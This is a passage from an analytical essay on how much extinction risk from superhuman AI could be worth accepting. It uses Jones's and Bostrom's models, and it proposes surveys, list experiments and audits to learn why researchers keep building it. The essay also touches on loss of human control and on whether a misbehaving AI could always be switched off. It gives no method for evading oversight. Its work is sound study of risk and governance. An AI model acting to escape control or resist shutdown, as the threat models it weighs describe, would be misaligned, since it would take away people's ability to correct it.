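To compare the two, he needs a value for life. A typical US estimate is $250,000 for a year of life, about six times what the average American consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so society should keep the AI running. But as people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because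 the 1% risk is then as bad as losing 10% of consumption, which cancels the gain.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, going from $40,000 to $80,000 is as good as going from $80,000 to $160,000. In that case, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as now, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. But if each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would consume 57% more than now and the total risk would be 4%.

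The answer also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk were 2% a year, its cost would be 12% of consumption from the start. That is more than the 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever assumption about consumption is right.

In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk when it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones uses γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a γ of 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and at 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

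| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubles | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, lifespan doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how good money can make a life. If a year at today's American consumption is worth 6, a year of unlimited consumption is worth only 7.

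Longer lives make a large difference because their value isn't capped the way the value of extra income is. A second century of life can be as good as the first, whereas a second million dollars is worth much less than the first. By Jones's formula, with γ at 2, doubling the average lifespan would justify an extinction risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. Raising growth to 10% as well would add only about 3 percentage points.

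A researcher who mainly hopes to make people richer has a weak case for accepting a 10% risk of extinction, unless the value of extra money falls unusually slowly as people get richer. One who expects AI to double lifespans has a much better case, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a much smaller increase. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5% and life expectancy from 85 to 95, as in their forecasts, Jones's formula with γ at 2 would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 9%. That is an overestimate, because it assumes that the gains arrive immediately, whereas the experts were forecasting for 2050 and 2100.

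### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Bostrom starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. If superintelligence could save them, every day of delay means more deaths, and people who demand caution may not be counting those deaths. He gets a highest acceptable risk of 97% by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so that people lived for another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people can otherwise expect, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

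Those figures compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make it safer. He counts only people who are already alive, and in the basic version he values every year of life equally, however far in the future it is. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

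t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk falls by 10% of its current level every year. The best choice is to wait 9.4 years before launch if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 18.6%.

If 100 people face a 50% risk and launch now, 50 will survive on average. If they wait a year, two or three will die of ordinary causes, but the risk will fall to 45%. About 54 will then survive on average, so they should wait. When the risk has fallen to 18.6%, launching saves 81.4 people on average and waiting another year saves 81.2, so waiting no longer helps.

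But Bostrom's death rate is too high for a decision about the next few years. He assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The real rate is lower because most people are fairly young. If the starting risk is 20%, using 0.75% in his formula increases the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years.

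Other assumptions also change the answer. According to Bostrom's tables, if the starting risk is 20% and people value each future year 3% less than the year before, they should wait 2.6 years before launching superintelligence. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, they should launch immediately. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot, although the average number of years would be the same.

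Bostrom advises developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before putting it into general use. He expects safety research to go fastest once engineers can study the real system, so a pause of a few months or years at that point should reduce the risk more than an equal pause today. This advice depends on whether the company that builds the system can control it and protect it from theft during the pause.

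### Whether future generations count

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live after us from being born. Bostrom leaves them out of this calculation, although much of his earlier work was about them. When critics objected in the comments, he replied that he doesn't think counting only existing people is the correct view, all things considered. But he said it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth working out.

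Counting future people can lengthen the best delay before launching AGI from months to decades. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* aims to give humanity the best chance of a long future. It finds that, if other dangers are small, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, that takes about 29 years. About 1.8 billion people would die in that time at the present rate, and some of them might have lived for centuries if an earlier launch had gone well.

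Someone who counts only existing people could find that sacrifice outrageous. A couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child, because the child never exists. On this view, we owe nothing to people who will never exist, and it would be perverse to let a dying woman go without a cure for their sake.

However, if extinction is bad only for the people it kills, it would not be wrong for everyone alive to agree to live happily, have no children, and let humanity end with them. Many people would consider that a terrible loss. A critic of Bostrom in the comments argued that existing people care about humanity's future, so even a calculation limited to them should include that concern. Bostrom answered that voters and governments give little weight to people born thousands of years from now, and often leave future generations with large debts. The critic pointed to climate policy and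 nuclear waste storage, which do take account of people not yet born.

Future people could affect the decision even if each counted for very little. Häggström cites an estimate of ten million billion future people. If each counted for a millionth as much as someone alive today, together they would still outweigh everyone now living. The estimate could be far too high, and someone who expects machine successors to live equally valuable lives may see less of a loss in human extinction. But a researcher who ignores future people altogether is making a large moral assumption.

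Häggström cares about future generations but now thinks arguing about them is an impractical detour. If AI might kill everybody by 2030, he says, there is no need to argue about people a million years from now.

Giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. In Jones's model, it lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, from 7.1% to 3.1% with unlimited consumption and γ at 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. This rise depends on comparing AI now with a world that never gets those longer lives. If humanity could have them 50 years later at much less risk, nearly all future generations would still benefit.

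### Later or narrower AI

The same problem affects any defence that compares a world with the benefits of AI to one that never gets them. People who want to slow AI development generally ask whether humanity could get most of those benefits later, or from less dangerous systems. Few of them want it to give up benefits such as new medicines for ever.

Suppose superhuman AI would stop all deaths the moment it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to about 62 million deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average. If the risk is 10% and a year of safety work would cut it to 9%, waiting would save 83 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost to the delay, so even someone who counts only present people should wait. In reality, a new drug takes years to test and distribute, so a year's delay would probably lead to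 fewer deaths than this.

Jones leaves safety research out of his model and says it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't fall any further. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in 2024 to include pauses. In August 2025, he found an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing was the best choice in some cases.

A defender can reply that delay might not make AI safer. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. If governments paused too early and saw no benefit, they might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, but a researcher who relies on them has to argue that these dangers outweigh the value of extra time for safety work, and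 can't just point to the benefits of AI.

Narrower AI could reduce the harm of delaying superintelligence. A system that only designed drugs could save lives without being able to run a company or build its own successor. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to launch superintelligence later, and he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress. His example is a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people would then face less risk from waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence than they would from waiting ten years today.

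One commenter complained that Bostrom tests the effect of medical progress without estimating how likely it is. The likelihood matters because, if narrower AI could provide most of the new medicines within 20 years, building superhuman AI now would add much less benefit. The case for building it is stronger if curing ageing requires superhuman AI, but the researcher still has to explain why she can't wait until it is safer.

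### Deciding for other people

Even a favourable calculation wouldn't give a researcher permission to risk everyone else's lives. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper leaves out consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and doubts that they would get it. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would think you were mad and wouldn't name even 1%.

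That is a guess, and people are often wrong about what others would choose. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. A healthy young critic of AI may similarly underestimate how much a dying person would risk for a cure. But this is a better reason to ask people what risks they would accept than to decide for them.

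A defender can also reply that nobody has asked dying people whether they consent to a delay. A woman with cancer might reasonably object if a government stopped a company from finding the drug that would save her. But the government wouldn't have given her cancer, whereas a company that launched an AI that killed people would have caused their deaths, including those of people who had refused the gamble. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. The woman's objection still shows that a pause needs public support too, and that its supporters should take into account the harm that waiting does.

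### Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, but the benefits of AI might go mostly to some people. Suppose AI would give everyone 20 more years of life. A man with five years left should accept an extinction risk of up to 80%, because a 20% chance of 25 years is worth five years for certain. A child with 75 years left should accept only about 21%. At a risk of 30%, the man gains from launching the AI and the child loses, though both have judged the odds correctly.

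Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict over when to launch advanced AI. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, that favors launching sooner. But the sick would gain only if they got the resulting treatments, and a badly off child still has a lifetime to lose.

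Jones's model also implies that poor people should accept more risk, because extra money is worth more to them. Yet experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to raise growth less in poorer countries than in rich ones. Some feared that robots would take the factory jobs that have traditionally made poor countries richer. Poor countries might still gain a great deal from better medicine, since most deaths from malaria and tuberculosis happen there.

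The risk worth taking can be much smaller if the gains are unequal. On the scale used earlier, an ordinary year of life is worth 6 and a year of unlimited wealth is worth 7. If everyone moved from 6 to 7, the gain would justify a risk of about 14%, assuming that consumption would otherwise stay the same. If only a tenth of people moved to 7 and the rest stayed at 6, the average would be 6.1, and the gain would justify a risk of only 1.6%. Jones doesn't model unequal gains, because he gives everyone the same consumption.

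Governments could tax the winners and share the money, but only if they still had the power to do so. One of Bostrom's commenters feared that a small group might control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. Another replied that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines could do everything better, though a third pointed out that powerful people sometimes enjoy dominating others. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that if AI progresses rapidly, there is roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A researcher who counts every outcome short of extinction as a success therefore overestimates the benefits.

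### When the defence succeeds

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10% and says that curing cancer is worth it. Her argument compares building superhuman AI now with never curing cancer. She also needs to explain why a slower or narrower approach wouldn't produce the cure with less danger.

She might answer that less careful developers are catching up, so a year's delay would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. That would save about 17 million present lives on average but lose up to 62 million. If she counts future generations, she also needs to believe that other dangers reduce humanity's chance of survival by at least 0.2 percentage points a year, since otherwise waiting would still improve that chance. She also has to consider the healthy child, for whom the risk outweighs the benefit, and the people who would get little of the new wealth.

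If she has done all this, she isn't underweighting the risk, even if some of her estimates are wrong. A critic could dispute the 0.2 points, or argue that she has no right to act without the public's consent, but couldn't fairly say that she ignored what other people stood to lose. A colleague might give the same 10% and the same hope of curing cancer without ever having considered what a year's delay might achieve. That hope is a good reason to want AI, but the colleague hasn't explained why it should be built now.

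## What evidence would settle the dispute

A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and still works on AI may have weighed the danger carefully, or she may not care about it. Her choice to work on AI is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires knowing what else each one predicts about her.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Critics and defenders have offered five main explanations for why people build superhuman AI despite the danger:

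- **Zeal:** she feels a duty to build it that outweighs any harm.
- **Indifference to human survival:** she wouldn't mind if machines replaced people.
- **Biased odds:** she wants people to survive, but wishful thinking has lowered her estimate of the risk.
- **Competition:** she would rather everyone stopped, but she expects rivals to build it anyway.
- **Reasoned acceptance:** she has counted everyone's gains and losses and thinks the benefits of building now justify the risk.

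| Explanation | Odds of extinction she gives | Outcomes she values | Response to new evidence of danger | View of a binding joint slowdown | Conduct if leaving cost her nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeal | Any, and they never change | The machine itself, or the paradise it will bring | Changes nothing | Opposes it | Stays |
| Indifference | Any, perhaps accurate | Thriving minds, human or not | Raises her odds but keeps her plans | Opposes it, unless it would lead to better machines | Stays |
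| Biased odds | Low | Human survival | Finds fault with it, but readily accepts good news | Sees little need for it | Stays, though her odds may rise once she has no stake |
| Competition | Often high | Human survival | Raises her odds and wants an agreement more | Supports it | Stays while rivals are racing |
| Reasoned acceptance | Below her threshold | Human survival and large benefits for everyone | Raises her odds, and stops if they pass her threshold | Supports it if waiting would do more good than harm | Stays while her odds are below her threshold |

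All five explanations predict that she will stay, so her staying doesn't favor one over another. The last column is more useful for identifying people who fit none of the rows, such as someone who stays only for the pay and would quit if she could keep her shares.

Her view of a joint slowdown is more informative. Suppose an observer considers all five explanations equally likely, and thinks the chance that she would support a slowdown is 90% if the explanation is competition, 50% if it is reasoned acceptance, 30% if it is biased odds, and 10% if it is either zeal or indifference. If she does support one, the probability of competition rises from 20% to 47%, and that of zeal falls from 20% to 5%. These figures are invented, but any similar set would also make competition more likely and zeal less likely.

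We can't learn much just from a researcher putting high odds on extinction. Evan Hubinger wrote that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", as quoted in Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, so it is hard to accuse him of dismissing the risk. But the other four explanations are all compatible with high odds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites similar warnings from company leaders and argues that the people racing to build superintelligence, to the extent that they fear catastrophe, are stuck in a collective action problem. That may be true, but we can't tell from their warnings.

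A conditional pledge would be a better test. Employees could promise to stop working on the most capable systems if 90% of their counterparts at every leading company made the same promise. Someone who kept working only because of competition should sign, since she wouldn't have to stop unless nearly everyone else did, while someone who welcomed machine successors would have no reason to. The pledge would have to be enforceable, or people could sign it just to look responsible.

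More than one explanation can apply to the same person. She might exaggerate her rivals' recklessness because she enjoys the work, which would combine competition with bias. A study should therefore estimate how much each explanation contributes, and for how many people.

### A random sample of frontier staff

Nobody has published a survey of a random sample of staff at frontier AI companies, the people whose motives are most in dispute. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 people, out of 182 invited. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had previously. The interviewers found ten of the 25 through personal connections and recommendations, and the others through papers and conference workshops.

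Of the 182 people invited, 25 responded, and 20 of them considered automated AI research an urgent risk. Because nobody knows what the other 157 thought, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. If 80% of a random sample had replied and 30% of them had given a particular answer, the range for the whole sample would be 24% to 44%. Learning much about frontier staff would require a response rate closer to 80%.

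A newer set of interviews names its subjects. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former employees of AI companies and published 12 of the interviews, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews still show what reasons people give. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

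A better survey would draw names at random from the companies' staff lists and let an independent organisation collect the answers without recording who gave them. It would ask separately about:

- the probability that AI kills everyone, and the probability that people survive but lose control for ever
- how much would be lost if thriving machines replaced humanity
- the highest risk of extinction at which she would want superhuman AI built, first considering only herself and then considering everyone

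A researcher's survey answers would show whether a critic disagrees with her about the odds or about values. They could also reveal a conflict in her position. If she puts the risk at 10% and would accept 20% for herself but only 2% for everyone, then by her own estimate her work imposes more risk on everyone than she considers acceptable. She may have a good reason for continuing, such as making the system safer, and the survey could include a question about it.

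People might adjust their answers to look consistent. An employee who has just put the risk at 10% may be reluctant to set a limit of 2%. The people running the survey could ask half the respondents about the limit first and check whether the order changes the answers.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a public survey, comes close to this design. It asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction within a decade or two, how great the impact on society would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and whether to speed up AI progress, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely. But the impact question doesn't show whether respondents think extinction would be bad, since someone who wanted machines to replace humanity could also call the impact on society catastrophic. The survey also doesn't ask what risk respondents would accept,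 and its sliders start at zero, which may lower the answers.

Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports a suspicion that technology leaders' warnings are marketing. Anonymous answers could also test this. The leaders should give lower odds of extinction anonymously than in public if their warnings are marketing, and higher odds if their employers' disapproval is holding them back.

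### Choosing between risk, benefits and delay

Few people have worked out the highest risk of extinction they would accept, so many would invent an answer if asked. A choice experiment, one common version of which is called a conjoint experiment, avoids this by asking people to choose between specific options. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes conjoint experiments among the designs for studying complex preferences and sensitive attitudes.

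For example, an employee at a frontier AI company might choose between two AI programmes that would both cure most diseases. One launches in five years with a 10% risk of human extinction, and the other launches in 15 years with a 4% risk. Suppose she prefers to wait, but would choose the earlier launch if the risk of the later one rose to 7%. She then considers ten years of delay about as bad as three percentage points of extinction risk.

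If she counted only people alive today and expected the AI to stop all deaths at once, she should consider ten years of delay as bad as about 7.5 percentage points of extinction risk, since 0.75% of people die each year. She considers it only as bad as three points, so she may care about future generations or doubt that the cures would work so quickly.

The experiment can also vary whether all rivals would have to wait too. A participant who chooses the early launch only when rivals are free to race fits the competition explanation. Other pairs can vary whether extinction would leave behind a civilisation of happy machines or an empty planet. A participant who accepts a much greater risk when the machines would survive is at least partly a successionist, even if she doesn't call herself one.

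Such answers could replace some of the guesswork in economic models. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, the highest acceptable risk depends on how strongly people dislike risk. A choice experiment could measure this dislike among AI researchers and the public, and show whether the two groups differ.

The choices in such a survey would be hypothetical, with no real jobs or cures at stake, so researchers might choose more cautiously than they do at work. No known choice experiment has tested AI researchers in this way.

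### Hiding the answer in a list

An employee who would be content for machines to replace humanity may not admit it in a survey. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that people distort their answers to a sensitive question only if four conditions hold. They must have someone in mind who might judge or punish them, believe that this person could learn or guess their answer, think they know which answer the person wants, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An employee who fears her company will read her answers meets all four conditions.

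A list experiment protects employees' privacy by asking only how many statements they accept, not which ones. The survey randomly divides employees into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, such as "I studied mathematics at university" and "I have worked at more than one AI company". The other sees the same list plus "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity".

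Suppose people accept an average of 1.80 statements from the short list and 1.92 from the longer one. Because the survey assigned people to the lists at random, both groups should accept the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.12 must come from the added statement, so 12% of people accept it. Researchers can estimate this share without learning any one person's view, unless that person accepts every statement on the longer list.

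Chance can also make the averages differ, however. If each group has 500 people and the number of accepted statements has a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12.

So the share could be anywhere from about zero to 24%. To reduce the margin to 3 percentage points, the survey would need

2 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 8,500

people in each group, or 17,000 altogether.

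The method can reveal things that people conceal. After Kenya's 2007 elections, a survey of 1,927 people used lists to study vote buying. The counts that Blair and colleagues published imply that about 23% of people had voted for a politician or party because of money, considerably more than admitted it when asked directly. But the list and the direct question gave similar results when the question was only whether people had received money.

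Across 30 years of list experiments, Blair and colleagues found that people's reluctance to tell the truth usually shifted results by less than ten percentage points, and on some topics hardly at all. They calculate that a typical list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With a sample of 1,000, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than about 5.5 points.

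This makes the list experiment a poor way to find a small minority in a small workforce. If frontier companies employed 5,000 researchers and all of them took part, the margin of error would still be about 5.5 points, because chance would affect who saw which list. If 3% of them, or 150 people, would accept replacement by machines, the survey couldn't distinguish that share from zero. Having everyone answer two different lists, each including the same statement for only half of them, would reduce the margin only to about four points.

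A direct question would work better here. If only 3% of people accept the end of humanity, their lying could lower the result by at most three points. Investigators could also use randomised response, in which each person secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a one, says "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. They can then subtract the expected number of forced answers. With all 5,000 people taking part, the margin of error would be about a point and a half, though some people who rolled a one would probably refuse to say "yes".

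Even an exact count would not show how much influence each of the 150 people has. If one of them runs a company, his views may matter more than those of the other 149. The company's board could ask him for his views and put his answer on record.

### Testing how people respond to arguments

Researchers who want AI that outperforms humans soon also tend to think it will be easy to control. In his survey of 111 experts, Field asked whether people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. On a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, those who wanted such AI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Confidence that people could turn AI off may lead researchers to want it, or may result from wanting it. An experiment could help separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to hear the best case for worry, the best case against it,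 or a talk on another subject.

Field's own experiment falls short of this. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each of the four texts, so he could probably have detected only a large effect. The texts took less than five minutes to read. None argued that the danger was small, so he couldn't test whether people accept reassurance more easily than bad news.

An audience at Harvard University heard much more argument on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave to the same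 anonymous survey before and after the event.

The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. This exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only in large jumps. The average rose by about six points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

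People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates. None of the ten who described themselves as experts did, and two of them lowered theirs. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, and an argument shouldn't change someone's mind again each time they hear it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that experts are stubborn.

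The survey doesn't show how AI researchers would react to the arguments. Its respondents had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The comparison includes only 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended, and only eight of those 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject. Respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction.

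A longer exchange between opponents may reveal more about why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. According to the institute's summary, the worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants because they disagreed so strongly, so the figures don't measure how common either view is. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

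An experiment with staff at frontier AI companies should use new evidence as well as arguments. Before a safety test, each person could write down how much a good or bad result would change her estimate of the risk. Investigators could then compare her prediction with the actual change. Someone who predicted a change of five points in either direction, but changed her estimate by five points after good news and not at all after bad news, would be showing bias. Someone who said that no result would change her mind might be a zealot, or she might think the test was badly designed, so investigators should ask her to propose a better one.

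### Following people and auditing companies

Former employees of AI companies often sound more worried than current ones, but they may have been more worried before they left. To find out, investigators would have to question the same people before and after they left. Suppose those who later leave put the risk of extinction at 8% on average while employed and 14% afterwards. If colleagues who stayed went from 8% to 11% over the same period, three of the six percentage points probably came from events that affected everyone, such as the release of a new model. The other three might have come from no longer being influenced by the job, or from wanting to justify the decision to leave.

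Another test is to see how many employees quit soon after their shares vest, when they can leave without losing them. If many did, that would suggest money had been keeping them there. But employees with vested shares still have a financial interest in the company, because bad news could make the shares less valuable. To test whether that interest affects their estimates of the risk, investigators should question employees before and after they sell their shares, and compare them with colleagues who joined at about the same time and haven't sold. No published study is known to have followed staff at frontier AI companies through either vesting or a sale.

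People who keep working on AI because of competition should change their plans when the competition changes. If governments agreed on a slowdown with credible inspections, these people should welcome it, whereas a zealot would look for a way around it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already doubts that competition fully explains what companies do. According to Smartmania, he thinks they could stop on their own and that they exaggerate the extent to which the problem is purely one of coordination.

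Audits could test companies' claims to put safety first. An auditor could count the money, staff and computing power that a company devotes to safety, but the company can inflate these figures by relabelling ordinary product work as safety work. Cancelling a product is harder to fake, so the auditor should also record which products the company cancelled or delayed, what the delays cost, and which requests from safety staff it refused.

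A company's refusal to delay its work may be especially revealing. Suppose a company believes that a two-month delay would cost $2 billion and cut the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. If it refuses to wait, it is acting as though preventing extinction were worth less than $20 trillion, or about $2,400 for each person alive. Americans commonly value a year of life at about a hundred times that. Unless the company could show that waiting would have caused some other harm, such as letting a less careful rival get ahead, then by its own figures it would be giving the risk too little weight.

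If the company agreed to wait, that would show only that it valued preventing extinction at $20 trillion or more, and it might still be giving the risk too little weight. An audit also can't show whether an employee agrees with her company's decisions, since she may have argued against them and lost.

### What no survey can settle

None of these studies could measure the size of the extinction risk. If every AI researcher gave an estimate, we would know what researchers believe, but they could all be wrong. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that by March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with about three percentage points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the total at about one in six, with about ten percentage points from AI. More forecasts would make the average more precise, but not necessarily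 more accurate.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses a die to show how two people who know the same things can give very different numbers for a risk. You know that one of the die's six sides has a star and that three others might. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, you could answer one in six, counting only the side you are sure of. If they ask whether you could roll a star, you might answer four in six. CSET thinks AI risk is similar because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, not chance. It recommends reporting both numbers, the lower as "belief" and the higher as "plausibility".

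A survey that collected both numbers would help show which disagreements are real, but surveying more people wouldn't reveal how dangerous AI is. To learn more about the danger, engineers have to test AI systems, and even successful tests on today's systems would leave some doubt about a much more capable one.

Surveys can't settle what humanity's survival is worth. If 95% of researchers said that extinction would be the worst possible outcome, that wouldn't prove the other 5% wrong. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether people who may never be born should count, or whether happy machines would make up for human extinction. A worldwide survey could measure how many people consent to the risk, but it couldn't establish whether developers need their consent.
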